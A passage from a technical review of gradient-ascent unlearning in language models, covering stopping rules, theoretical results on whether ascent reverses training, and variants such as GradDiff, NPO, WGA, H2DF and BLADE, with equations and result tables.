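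Language-model results need the same caution. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues plot each method at the epoch with its highest forget quality, which they could identify only by using the retrained model. This favours unstable methods because it leaves out what happens after the peak. Even so, GA's forget quality stayed below 0.05 on the two larger splits.

Models also unlearn some examples faster than others, as earlier work on classifiers had found, so a stopping point that suits one example may be wrong for another. When Jang and colleagues unlearned five passages from the 1.3B language model, each in a separate run, the number of updates needed ranged from 4 to 10. If all five had shared one run, stopping at update 4 would probably have left some of them memorized, and continuing to update 10 would have pushed the fastest one far beyond its target.

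An easy dataset can hide these difficulties. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the original and retrained models are so similar that a method can seem to succeed by hardly changing the original. The study recommends measuring the gap between these two models before unlearning, and checking how much the result changes with a different step size or stopping time. Both checks also apply to language models, though the study's learning rates do not, because language models differ in architecture and optimizer.

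### Stopping rules

Developers can end a run after a fixed number of epochs, as Maini and colleagues did after five. This needs no extra data, but the stopping point doesn't adjust to what happens during the run. Results differed between seeds in Yao's experiments and between passages in Jang and colleagues' experiments, so no single number of epochs suits every case.

Jang and colleagues ended the run when the model's measured memorization of the forget set was no higher than for text it was not trained on. This rule requires a sample of unseen text that resembles the forget set, and they note that the result depends on which sample a developer chooses. They also set one threshold for all kinds of text. But a model can predict a standard software licence without having been trained on that particular copy, which it can't do for a personal letter. A shared threshold may therefore require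 too much forgetting of the licence and too little of the letter.

The threshold also does not measure damage to the rest of the model. In one OPT run by Lee, Rim and colleagues, dialogue ability collapsed after the first of the stopping rule's two scores had fallen far enough but before the second had. Lowering the learning rate or checking after every update would reduce the overshoot, but neither would help if the damage comes before the forgetting.

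The MUSE rule stops a run once the model's utility falls below the retrained model's. Applying it requires retained data for testing and a minimum acceptable score. A developer without a retrained model would have to choose that score some other way, for example by allowing a loss of two percentage points.

The rule applies only after the model has fallen below the floor, so the developer should return to the previous checkpoint if the last epoch did too much harm. The rule also cannot show that the model has forgotten anything. If the model falls below the floor before it forgets the text, the developer gets a usable model that still remembers it.

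The stopping point depends on which test developers use to detect damage. In the experiment by Dou and colleagues, a minimum MMLU score would not have revealed a problem with Mistral during the first three requests, even though its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, had nearly halved. A minimum MT-Bench score would have missed most of Llama's decline. Developers need at least one test of generated text and one of knowledge, and a model can still lose an ability that neither test covers.

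**Rewinding to a reference error.** SCRUB is a method for image classifiers that combines ascent on the forget set with training to preserve other predictions. In one version, the developer chooses the stopping point after training. The developer saves the model after each epoch and deliberately trains long enough to forget too much. The developer then measures the final model's error on held-out examples similar to the forget set, and goes back to the saved model whose error on the forget set is closest to that value.

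This corrects overshoot, which a one-sided threshold cannot do. It requires suitable held-out examples and enough storage for the checkpoints. Each checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. LoRA reduces the storage because the developer saves only the small matrices.

Applying the rule to plain ascent is risky because the target comes from the final model, which ascent may have ruined. SCRUB, by contrast, is designed to preserve that model's performance. Suppose the original classifier gets 10% of the held-out examples wrong and the collapsed one gets 90% wrong. The target would be 90% error, and rewinding would select a model that is almost as badly damaged. Measuring the target before unlearning avoids this problem, but the comparison then ignores how the run has changed the model on similar examples.

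Rewinding also works only if one of the saved models is good. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, the SCRUB runs stayed close to the original model throughout, so rewinding would have offered little choice. On TOFU's 5% and 10% splits, an epoch takes about 6 to 13 updates, so saving once per epoch could miss a good model that exists for only two or three updates.

**Selecting a checkpoint on validation data.** Yao used comparable text that the model had not seen to estimate a target range for the loss of each forget-set example. On the MUSE news corpus, the range ran from the median of the unseen text's losses to the 90th percentile. Yao then used a sample of 200 examples to choose the checkpoint where the share with losses below the range was closest to 50%, the share expected for unseen text.

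The target is only as good as the comparison text. For n examples with similar features, a standard bound on sampling error holds with probability 1 − δ:

```
largest error in the estimated cumulative distribution ≤ √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )
```

With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the estimated share below any given loss could be off by almost 14 percentage points. Grouping the examples more finely makes them more comparable but leaves fewer in each group. The bound also assumes that the comparison text has the same distribution as the forget set would have if the model had never seen it, and adding more examples can't correct a poor match.

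Yao's detailed results come from the H2DF method, which weakens the push on an example once its loss reaches the target. Even so, ten updates made a large difference:

| Examples relative to the target range | Expected for unseen text | Step 40 (selected) | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below | 50% | 57.5% | 28% |
| Inside | 40% | 12.5% | 16% |
| Above | 10% | 30% | 56% |

Between those two steps, the retain loss rose from 1.60 to 1.85. At the selected checkpoint, the share of examples below the range was fairly close to the intended share, but three times as many examples as expected were above it. Some articles were still too likely under the model while others had become abnormally unlikely, and a rule based on one share could not correct both. Plain ascent would probably spread the examples out further, since it keeps raising the loss at nearly full strength on examples already past the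 target.

A selection rule can also only choose from the checkpoints that the run produces. With another seed, the best checkpoint was the last one, at step 50, where 93% of the examples were still below the target range. A longer run might have reached that range, but with a third seed, 50 updates had already raised the forget loss to 1.53, compared with 0.96 for the second seed.

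## Whether ascent undoes training

Long runs of gradient ascent often damage a model, but ascent might still be a sound way to reverse training with the right step size and stopping point. Several papers test this in models simple enough to analyse exactly. One proves that a single well-chosen step nearly removes an example's influence. Others describe cases where ascent, usually combined with descent on the retain set, moves the model away from the retrained model from the start, or matches it only after running for almost as long as retraining would take. The outcome depends largely on how much the forget set has in common with the retain set.

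### Why a step up is not a step back

Consider a training run of two steps, the first on a forget example with loss F and the second on a retain example with loss R:

```
θ₁ = θ₀ − η ∇F(θ₀)
θ₂ = θ₁ − η ∇R(θ₁)
```

Retraining would take only the retain step, starting from θ₀. Compare that with one ascent step from θ₂:

```
retraining:   θ₀ − η ∇R(θ₀)
ascent:       θ₀ − η ∇R(θ₁) + η [ ∇F(θ₂) − ∇F(θ₀) ]
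```

The error in the bracket arises because the forget example's gradient has changed since training. If training raised a token's probability from 10% to 99%, the push on its logit fell from 90% of its maximum to 1%. One ascent step therefore undoes only about a ninetieth of the first descent step.

Saving the original gradient and adding it back would remove the bracketed term but leave another error, because training computed the retain gradient at θ₁, after the forget example had moved the weights, whereas retraining would compute it at θ₀. In a long training run, every later step depends on the earlier ones in this way. Each error is tiny when η is small, but they add up over many steps.

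Ascent would retrace training exactly if the developer had trained only on the forget set, using infinitely small steps. That is why ascent and descent follow the same curve in the earlier two-token example. Real training mixes the forget set with other data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a survey of the field that ascent "does not invert the original training trajectory" and starts a new one instead.

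The path would matter less if training always ended at the same minimum. The question would then be whether ascent points from the original minimum to the retrained one. At the original minimum, the forget and retain gradients cancel. If the retain loss is quadratic and the matrix H describes its curvature, the retrained weights are

```
θ_retrained = θ + H⁻¹ ∇L_forget(θ)
```

Ascent leaves out H⁻¹, so it moves too far in directions where the retain loss curves sharply and not far enough where it is flat. Suppose the forget gradient is (1, 1) and the retain loss has curvature 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second. Retraining would move the weights by (0.1, 1). The retain loss starts 0.55 above its minimum. The best ascent step, with η = 0.18, reduces this gap to 0.37, while a step with η = 1 increases it to 4.05.

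### One step of the right size

Melamed and colleagues prove that one ascent step can be enough to undo training when examples barely interact. They study a linear model with output w · x and a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, both of which classify examples as +1 or −1.

Their analysis relies on earlier theorems about where training leads. Once such a model classifies every training example correctly, further training with very small steps turns its weights towards a solution of this problem:

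```
minimize ½‖θ‖²   subject to   y_i N(θ, x_i) ≥ 1 for every example i
```

Here N is the model's output and y_i is the correct label. The solution uses the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. In the linear model it has a simple form:

```
w = Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i,   with every λ_i ≥ 0
```

Each λ_i measures how much example i contributes to the weights. Forgetting example l means subtracting λ_l y_l x_l from them, which is a multiple of that example's gradient. One ascent step of the right size can do this.

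The paper counts unlearning as successful if the new weights point in nearly the same direction as an approximate solution for the remaining examples. Direction is enough because scaling all the weights of these models does not change any predicted label. The definition has three tolerances, which limit the part of the solution's weights that the remaining examples cannot account for, how far contributing examples may exceed the required margin, and the angle between the new weights and the solution's weights.

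A fully retrained model passes this test, so a model that fails it has not been unlearned successfully. For a ReLU network, passing is weaker evidence of success, because many solutions can pass and the retrained model may be at a different one. The paper also leaves open how the test relates to attacks that try to detect whether an example was in the training data.

With ℓ as the loss and q_l as the model's margin on the example, the required step size is

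```
β = λ_l / |ℓ′(q_l)|,   where q_l = y_l N(θ, x_l)
```

For logistic loss, the denominator is 1 − p, the same push as in the token example. Dividing by it compensates for the weak gradient on a confidently predicted example. At a margin of 1, the model gives the correct label a probability of 73%, so the push is 27% of its maximum and β is about 3.7 times λ_l.

In a linear model with exactly orthogonal inputs, this step reduces the example's margin to zero. The model then gives each label a probability of 50%, as if it had never seen the example. Half a step would leave half the contribution in place. A second full step with the same β would make the model favour the wrong label. It would move the weights nearly twice as far as the first step did, because the push has risen from 27% to 50%.

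In the linear case with nearly orthogonal inputs, λ_l is close to 1/‖x_l‖², which a developer can compute from the example alone. In the network, λ_l depends on how the weights decompose into contributions from the whole training set. The method can forget several examples in a single step by giving each its own coefficient. An ordinary ascent step applies one learning rate to the whole batch, so it can remove too little of a confidently predicted example and too much of an uncertain one.

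For the linear model, the theorem guarantees closeness to the actual retrained model because the solution is unique, but for the network it guarantees closeness only to some approximate solution. Under the loosest data condition the theorem allows, the cosine between the two sets of weights is at least 0.918 with 10 training examples and 0.992 with 100.

That condition is still very strict. Inputs must have squared lengths within 10% of 1, and with 10 examples and 400 hidden units, the inner product of any two must be within about 6 × 10⁻⁷ of zero. Random vectors would need trillions of dimensions before their typical inner product was that small.

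The condition is probably stricter than necessary. Melamed and colleagues tested the network with 10 random examples in 1,000 dimensions, where a typical inner product is about 0.03, roughly 50,000 times the limit. They varied the step from zero to 1.5 times the predicted size, and the network still fit the remaining data worse when the step was far from that size.

They also show that the step need not harm predictions on new data. In their example, the data form two clusters, one for each label. Every training example helps the model classify others in its cluster, so when one is removed, many others still help in the same way.

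### What the retrained model would do on the forget set

*Ascent Fails to Forget* questions whether high error on the forget set is the right goal at all. Suppose a developer picks the forget set at random from the training data. The retrained model has never seen those examples, so to that model they are equivalent to test data. For any gap g between its accuracy on the two sets,

```
P( |Acc_test − Acc_forget| ≥ g ) ≤ 2 exp(−2 |F| g²)
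```

where |F| is the number of forgotten examples. With 500 examples, a gap of 10 percentage points or more has a probability below 0.01%. With only 10 examples, the bound tells us nothing about gaps smaller than about 19 points.

If the retrained model gets 93% of test images right, it should also get about 93% of a large random forget set right. The original model might get 100% of the forget set right, so unlearning should lower its accuracy there by about seven points. Gradient ascent keeps lowering it beyond that.

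The bound does not establish the paper's further conclusion that unlearning a random set is impossible without degrading the model. It applies to a model that did not use the forget set, whereas gradient ascent does use it. A large network could, in principle, get the forget-set examples wrong and still do well on test data, although it would not behave like the retrained model. The original model also usually has a lower loss on its training examples than a model retrained without them would, so a small amount of ascent can be appropriate.

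### When the two sets overlap

The same paper analyses logistic regression in which examples in the forget and retain sets resemble one another. Its theorems cover gradient difference, under the name descent-ascent. To make the equations solvable, it replaces the logistic loss with an exponential one. It also adds a ridge penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to keep the weights small, where λ is the penalty's strength throughout this subsection.

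**Identical examples.** Suppose there is one weight w and every example contributes the same loss, exp(−w). The average loss is then the same whether or not the developer removes part of the data, so the original and retrained models minimize the same function:

```
original and retrained:   exp(−w) + (λ/2) w²
descent-ascent:           exp(−w) − exp(−w) + (λ/2) w²
```

Setting the derivative of the top line to zero gives w exp(w) = 1/λ. With λ = 0.01, the solution is w ≈ 3.39 for both models. In the descent-ascent objective, the two loss terms cancel and only the penalty remains, so the minimum is at w = 0. If we read w as a logit, the probability of the correct label falls from 97% to 50%.

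The original model was already identical to the retrained one, so leaving it unchanged would have been perfect unlearning. Early stopping limits the damage, but every step moves the model further from the retrained one. With a step size of 1, descent-ascent takes about 69 steps to halve the weight. Plain ascent also shrinks the weight, reaching zero in about 30 steps and then continuing into negative values.

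The size of the error depends on how the objective weights the two sets. The objective averages the loss over each set separately, so the 100 forget examples together count as much as the 900 retain examples. If every example counted equally, the descent-ascent solution would be about 3.30, which is still on the wrong side of 3.39 but close to it.

**A group that belongs mostly to the retain set.** Identical data is an extreme case, but descent-ascent can also start in the wrong direction when the original and retrained models differ. Take 1,000 examples, of which the developer wants to forget 100. One group of 210 examples has a weight of its own, and 10 of its members are in the forget set. With the same penalty, the formulas in *Ascent Fails to Forget* give these values for the group's weight:

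| Model | Weight |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.24 |
| Retrained | 2.28 |
| Descent-ascent | 1.87 |

Deletion raises this group's share of the data from 21% to 22%, so retraining raises its weight a little. Descent-ascent lowers the weight because 10 of the group's members are in the forget set and each counts nine times as much as a retained example. The two methods move the weight in opposite directions whenever the number of forgotten members in the group is between about 1% and 11% of the number retained.

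Above that range, the forget set contains more than its proportional share of the group. Retraining would then also lower the group's weight, so descent-ascent starts in the right direction. If the whole group is in the forget set, the retrained weight is zero. Descent-ascent moves the weight towards zero but does not stop there, and with a weak enough penalty it continues without limit. This case is close to the one in which Melamed and colleagues prove that a single correctly sized step works.

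*Ascent Fails to Forget* concludes from the shrinking-penalty effect described earlier that even a few steps could make a model diverge. However, that effect concerns where the run ends, not how fast it gets there. With identical examples and λ = 0.0001, the retrained weight is 7.23 and the eventual error is larger, but descent-ascent with a step size of 1 would need about 6,900 steps to halve the weight.

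Partial overlap can cause the same problem. The paper considers a group of retain examples with coordinates (1, c) and a group of forget examples with coordinates (c, 1), where c sets how similar the groups are. Descent-ascent has no exact solution here, but the paper derives bounds and finds numerically that the method moves away from the retrained model over a range of group sizes and similarities.

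**Four points that later training cannot repair.** Developers might hope to fix such errors by training on the retain set afterwards. The paper gives an example in which this fails. A small sigmoid network with two weights, a and b, classifies a position x by the sign of ax + bx². The training data sits at four positions:

| Position | Label | Copies at first | After removing two | As descent-ascent counts them |
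|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Negative | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | Positive | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Negative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Positive | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The network cannot classify all four positions correctly. Its output has the form x(a + bx), which changes sign at most once among positive positions, but the labels there go from positive to negative and back. The original model therefore gets the single example at position 3 wrong and the other 13 right. Retraining would keep the same boundary and get 11 examples right and 1 wrong.

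Descent-ascent subtracts the loss on the two forgotten copies at position 4 from the loss on the two retained ones, so that position drops out of the objective. The boundary that best fits the other three positions puts position 4 on the wrong side, so the model gets 10 of the 12 retained examples right and misses the two at position 4.

This worse boundary is also a local minimum of the ordinary training loss, so if descent-ascent takes the model there, later gradient descent on the retain set will keep it there. The claim is only about where the minima are, so a short run might not reach this one, and a large or noisy training step might escape it. Giving the forget set a different weight would avoid this failure, but the paper notes that one could build a similar example for any fixed weighting.

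### When deletion requires learning something new

Treating unlearning as training in reverse assumes that forgetting only removes what a model has learned. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) construct a counterexample in which the retrained model relies on a feature that the original never learned.

Each input contains two signs, each +1 or −1, and a shortcut, which is a number that always predicts the label. In the retain set, the label equals the product of the two signs. This is an XOR pattern, so neither sign alone predicts the label. In the forget set, the label is the opposite of the product. The signs are scaled so that even a very small forget set exactly cancels the pattern in the rest of the data.

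A small quadratic network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. The product becomes useful once the forget set is removed, and a network retrained for long enough on the remaining data relies on the product so heavily that the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison. An unlearning method therefore has to learn the product to match the retrained network.

Gradient ascent eventually reaches the retrained model's balance between the shortcut and the product. The product predicts the wrong label in the forget set, so raising the loss there pushes the network to use the product in the way that is correct for the retain set. Training on random labels for the forget set never reaches that balance. With a 1% forget set, it settles with the shortcut about 50 times as strong as the product.

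The drawback is that ascent can take nearly as long as the original training. Suppose the original and retrained models both train for time T. Dolgova and colleagues prove that, for any fraction below 100%, such as 90%, ascent can need at least that fraction of T to match the balance. This holds for long training runs if the network's initial weights on the signs are small enough or the shortcut is strong enough.

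The slow start of ascent accounts for this. While the product still has little influence, every example has the same margin m. With c as the strength of the shortcut, the equations are

```
training on all data:       m′(t) =  c² / (1 + exp(m))
ascent on the forget set:   m′(t) = −c² / (1 + exp(m))
```

During this phase ascent really does run training backwards, and so it takes just as long.

The theorem is about training time, not computation. A step of ascent processes only the forget set, so if that set is 1% of the data, the step takes about a hundredth as much computation as a retraining step on all the remaining data. Ascent could run for 90% of the retraining time and still use less than 1% of the computation.

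Two models can also have the same balance of features and still differ. The strength of the shortcut in this analysis depends on the square of its weight, so it can be the same for a network that uses the shortcut correctly and one that uses it in reverse. If ascent continues after the balance matches, it eventually makes that weight negative.

Dolgova and colleagues prove that two models with the same outputs but different features can give different outputs after one more training step on their output layers. A developer who handles deletion requests one after another would take many such steps.

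Their image experiments tested NegGrad+, which adds training on the retain set, but not plain ascent. They removed 20% of CIFAR-100 from a small vision transformer, then froze each model's features and trained a new output layer to recognize flowers. The mismatch column measures how much of the retrained model's features is missing.

| Model | Feature mismatch | Flower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.3% |
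| Original, before unlearning | 0.049 | 89.7% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.4% |

By this measure, NegGrad+ left the model further from the retrained one than it had been before unlearning. The unlearned model mostly lacked features that retraining would have produced, which fits the view that NegGrad+ suppressed too much.

### How the results fit together

The positive and negative results do not contradict one another, because they make different assumptions:

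| Result | Overlap between forget and retain sets | Steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melamed and colleagues | Almost none | One, sized for the example | Close to a solution for the remaining data |
| Identical examples | Complete | Any number of small steps | Further from the retrained model at every step |
| Four points | Forgotten examples have exact copies in the retain set | Enough to reach a minimum | A worse minimum that later descent may not escape |
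| Dolgova and colleagues | Same shortcut, opposite second pattern | Very small steps for up to about the retraining time | The retrained model's balance of features |

The number of steps also explains why the success of one step doesn't contradict the linear-divergence theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which likewise assumes nearly orthogonal examples. The first step can remove an example's contribution, and later steps push the model further past that point.

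The single-step theorem is hard to apply to a language model. It assumes that training has fitted every example, which may be nearly true after fine-tuning on TOFU but not after pretraining on a huge text collection. It also assumes that the examples' gradients are nearly orthogonal, which is unlikely because passages of text share words, grammar and facts. Finally, AdamW's first update is not a multiple of the theorem's gradient step, because AdamW rescales it so that nearly every weight moves by about the same amount.

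The result about random forget sets applies more easily to language models because it doesn't depend on the kind of model. A language model retrained without a random sample of passages should predict them about as well as other unseen text. Jang and colleagues' stopping rule rests on the same idea, although their easily extracted passages were not a random sample of the training data. Real unlearning requests usually concern one person or one book, so the bound does not apply to them directly.

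Training examples for language models often overlap, and some cases closely resemble that of identical examples. Suppose a programmer asks a developer to remove a code repository that includes a standard software licence. Thousands of other repositories contain the same licence, so a model retrained without that repository could still recite it. Ascent on the whole repository would still make the model less likely to produce the licence. The size of this error in a real model is unknown, because the exact formulas apply only to logistic regression.

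The four-point network and the shortcut network are further from practice. They prove that certain failures are possible, but not common. A language model has billions of weights instead of two, which may give it ways around a poor local minimum. The shortcut example depends on a small forget set exactly cancelling a pattern in all the other data. Removing a few passages from a large pretraining collection seems unlikely to change a model's features as much as that, though removing a large share of a fine-tuning set could come closer to that effect.

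## Changes that limit the damage

Plain ascent has nothing to counter the damage it does to other text, and it keeps pushing on text the model has already forgotten. Researchers have tried to fix one or both problems by adding losses, reweighting tokens, setting targets or restricting the weights. One group has dropped ascent from training. Most of these changes keep the model usable for longer, but few bring it close to a retrained model on every measure.

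### Losses that pull the other way

Gradient difference (GradDiff) combines ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. With λ as the weight on the retain loss, it minimizes

```
L_GradDiff(θ) = λ L_retain(θ) − L_forget(θ)

θ ← θ − η λ ∇L_retain(θ) + η ∇L_forget(θ)
```

A KL penalty replaces the retain loss with a measure of how far the model's predictions on the retain set have moved from those of the original model θ₀:

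```
L_GA+KL(θ) = λ E_retain[ KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ₀) ] − L_forget(θ)
```

The retain loss and the KL penalty are both weak at first. The retain loss pushes on each token with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so the push is small for text the model already predicts well. The gradient of the KL penalty is exactly zero at the original model. Both terms get stronger only as the model changes. The forget loss has no upper limit, so the combined objective can keep falling as long as the forget loss rises faster than λ times the retain loss or KL penalty.

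Consider one weight that affects two texts. Moving it lowers the logit of a forget-set token by some amount and the logit of a retain-set token by half as much. Both tokens start at 99% in a two-token vocabulary, and λ is 1:

| Forget-set token | Retain-set token |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 9% |

GradDiff keeps moving down this table because the push from the forget token is always at least twice the opposing push. Any λ below 2 gives the same outcome, though values closer to 2 slow the movement. With λ above 2, the retain loss dominates from the first step and the model forgets nothing. A real network has many weights, so it can usually lower one token's probability with less harm to the other's. But having many weights also lets ascent continue in directions that the retain examples do not cover.

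Experiments with a KL penalty have gone wrong in both directions. When Wang and colleagues added one to ascent, utility still ended at zero on TOFU's 5% and 10% splits, for both Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. On the MUSE news corpus, the same combination kept most of the model's retained knowledge, with a score of 44.8 against 55.2 originally. However, its knowledge score on the forget set was still 50.2, compared with 33.1 for the retrained model, according to the comparison that Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*

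GradDiff's results also depend on the data. In tests by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues on TOFU's 10% split, Llama-3.2-1B had a utility of 0.435 after GradDiff, compared with zero after plain ascent and 0.591 after retraining. On the Harry Potter corpus, GradDiff's retained-knowledge score fell to 0.004, compared with 0.687 for the retrained model. GradDiff also needs a second forward and backward pass at every step, and a retain set that represents what the developer wants to keep.

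Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, choose the opposing examples more carefully. They pair each forget example with K − 1 "normal" ones, which are similar examples from the retain set, safe replies such as "I don't know", or harmless text written by GPT-4o-mini. Ordinary label smoothing moves some of the target probability to other labels. Here a smoothing rate r divides the training weight among the examples instead:

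```
weight on the forget example:    −(1 − r (K − 1)/K)
weight on each normal example:   −r/K
```

The method applies gradient descent to examples with positive weights and gradient ascent to those with negative weights, so r = 0 is plain gradient ascent. With K = 5 and r = −2, the forget example gets a weight of −2.6 and each normal example gets +0.4. The method therefore resembles GradDiff, and a negative r strengthens the ascent term.

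On TOFU's 1% split, the best smoothing rate raised OPT-2.7B's forget quality from 0.054 to 0.405. For Llama-2-7B, plain ascent scored 0.0068, and no rate improved on that with similar examples from the retain set, although text from GPT-4o-mini raised the score to 0.27. After OPT-2.7B unlearned a Harry Potter novel, its perplexity on ordinary text was about 10⁷¹ with plain ascent and 670,000 with r = −2. A model that had not trained on the novel scored 14.3, so the smoothed model was still unusable. The best rate differs between models, and the sign in the paper's formula for it conflicts with the weights above, so a developer would have to find the rate by trial.

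### Weighting the tokens

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which Wang and colleagues propose, changes the ascent term itself. It multiplies each target token's log-probability by a power of that token's current probability:

```
L_WGA(θ) = E[ Σ_t w_t log p_t ],   w_t = p_t^α
```

If the weight stays fixed within each step, the push on the target's logit changes from 1 − p to p^α (1 − p):

| Target's probability | Plain ascent | WGA, α = 1 | WGA, α = 5 |
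|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.059 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.000009 |

With α = 5, the value used on TOFU's 5% split, the push is strongest when the token's probability is 83% and is almost zero by 10%. Wang and colleagues describe this effect as a form of early stopping, which here applies to each token separately.

With a KL penalty added, WGA left Llama-2-7B with a utility of 0.644 on the 5% split, slightly above its original 0.635, whereas ascent with the same kind of penalty reduced utility to zero. Phi-1.5's utility fell from 0.523 to 0.511. Forget quality, converted here from logarithms, was about 0.27 for Phi-1.5 but only 8 × 10⁻⁸ for Llama-2-7B, and both models failed the test on the 10% split. The utility score also did not reflect all the damage, since a separate measure of how much of the retained answers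 could still be extracted from Llama-2-7B fell from 0.83 to 0.47.

WGA reduces the push on tokens that the model has already forgotten, but it does not protect common words. After fine-tuning, a model may assign "mechanic" and the words "worked as a" before it equally high probabilities. The common words are easier to predict from grammar alone, so they may stay likely for longer and continue to be pushed down strongly. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* addresses this by leaving general words out of the loss, but most of the utility loss in its TOFU test remained.

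### A push that fades

Negative preference optimization (NPO) reduces the push on a whole answer as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the original model. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization by keeping only the term for the rejected response:

```
L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) E[ log(1 + ρ^β) ],   ρ = p_θ(y | x) / p_θ₀(y | x)

∇L_NPO(θ) = E[ W ∇ log p_θ(y | x) ],   W = 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β)
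```

NPO's gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by an adaptive weight W, which starts at 1 and falls towards zero. Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-probability of a 30-token answer has fallen by 30, an average of one per token. Then W is about 0.095, so the answer's gradient is less than a tenth of what it would be under plain ascent. As β approaches zero, W stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

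Because this weight fades, NPO diverges only logarithmically in Zhang and colleagues' logistic-regression theorem, although its predictions never converge. On TOFU's 5% split, only methods based on NPO exceeded a forget quality of 0.05. On the 10% split, only NPO with a retain loss exceeded that level while preserving most of the model's utility.

Surprisingly, the retain loss also improved forgetting. Forget quality on the 10% split rose as Zhang and colleagues increased the retain weight from 0 to 2, then fell as they raised it towards 5. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, which would bring the output closer to the retrained model's fluent but wrong answers. The weight still needs tuning, and they set it to 12 when removing 90% of TOFU's fictitious authors.

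NPO sometimes behaves much like ascent. In Yao's 50-step run on the MUSE news corpus, NPO ended with a forget loss of 1.858 and a retain loss of 2.010, each within 0.01 of ascent's figure. W may have barely fallen by then. W depends only on how far the answer's probability has moved from its value under the original model, and does not estimate how a retrained model would treat the answer.

### A push with a target

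Yao's H2DF method builds such an estimate into the loss, using the target range from unseen text that also guided the choice of checkpoint. With a_i and b_i as the lower and upper targets for forget example i, and s_i as its average loss, it minimizes

```
L_i = h(a_i − s_i) + γ h(s_i − b_i),   h(u) = τ log(1 + exp(u/τ))

push on s_i = σ((a_i − s_i)/τ) − γ σ((s_i − b_i)/τ)
```

Here σ is the sigmoid function, τ sets how gradually the push changes, and γ weights the upper target. For a band from 1.4 to 2.2, with the τ of 0.25 and γ of 0.5 from the MUSE runs, the push is as follows:

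| Example's loss | Push | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.98 | Almost the same as plain ascent |
| 1.4 | +0.48 | About half the push |
| 1.8 | +0.08 | Almost none |
| 2.2 | −0.21 | Lowers the loss |
| 3.0 | −0.48 | Lowers the loss more strongly |

On TOFU, Yao ran H2DF with only the lower target and added a retain batch at every tenth step. The results closely matched those of GradDiff, which uses a retain batch at every step. Over three seeds, H2DF had an average forget loss of 1.528 and a retain loss of 1.165, compared with 1.499 and 1.162 for GradDiff.

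The two-sided version damaged the MUSE news model less than ascent did, with a retain loss of 1.666 against 2.018. It also forgot less, with a forget loss of 1.557 against 1.865, so this comparison does not show that it affected the forget data more selectively. The upper target helped. At step 40, 30% of a validation sample was above the band, compared with 47% when Yao removed that target, and the retain loss was also lower with the target.

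But the band controls only the direct push on each example's loss. Updates for one example still change the loss on others, and Yao notes that the method puts no limit on the Jacobian. At the selected checkpoint, only 13% of the full forget set was inside a band meant to hold 40%. MUSE's privacy score was −96.5, barely different from the original model's −99.8, so an attacker could still easily recognize the articles as training data. Results also varied widely with the seed.

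Toufikuzzaman and colleagues define the end point differently in BLADE. Their forget loss looks at the model's uncertainty at each position, measured by the entropy H of its predictions, and ignores which token actually came next:

```
L_forget = (1/N) Σ_t max(0, τ log V − H(p_t)),   H(p) = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)
```

N is the number of tokens, V is the vocabulary size, and τ is now a fraction between 0 and 1. Entropy is highest, at log V, when all tokens are equally likely. With τ = 0.5 and a vocabulary of 32,000, a position's gradient becomes exactly zero once the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 179 tokens.

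BLADE adds two protections to this clamped loss. Before each forgetting step, it trains on the retain set to repair earlier damage. It also raises the weight on the retain loss whenever that loss exceeds a set limit, and lowers the weight only slowly afterwards. All updates go through LoRA. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues changed one part at a time on the Harry Potter corpus, using a single seed:

| Version | Retained knowledge | Combined score |
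|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.658 | 0.823 |
| Entropy loss without the clamp | 0.604 | 0.780 |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 0.306 | 0.459 |
| No retain limit in the forgetting step | 0.092 | 0.233 |
| Gradient ascent as the forget loss | 0.060 | 0.160 |

The clamp made a small difference. Replacing the entropy loss with gradient ascent ruined the model even with every other protection in place. But the entropy loss also failed when the forgetting step had no retain limit.

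A retrained model would not be highly uncertain at every position, since it could still predict the grammar of an answer about someone it had never read about. On TOFU's 10% split, the retrained 1B model gave the forget-set answers a probability of 0.116 and had a word overlap of 0.379 with them. With BLADE, these figures were 0.009 and 0.039. The combined score rewards values below the retrained model's, so BLADE scored 0.803 and the retrained model 0.677. BLADE came second on the MUSE news corpus, and fine-tuning the model on the forgotten data again weakened the forgetting.

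### Limits on the weights

Garg and colleagues keep GradDiff's loss and restrict the change it can make to the weights. In the feedforward layers, their method passes every entry of LoRA's update, A Bᵀ, through a bounded function before adding it to the frozen weights W₀:

```
ordinary LoRA:   W = W₀ + A Bᵀ
bounded LoRA:    W = W₀ + φ(A Bᵀ),   φ(u) = tanh(u) or sin(ωu)
```

No entry of W can then move more than 1 from its original value, however large A and B become. With tanh, the gradient also shrinks as an entry approaches this limit. With sine, the change to an entry starts to fall once the input passes the function's peak, so a constant push in one direction no longer produces ever-larger changes.

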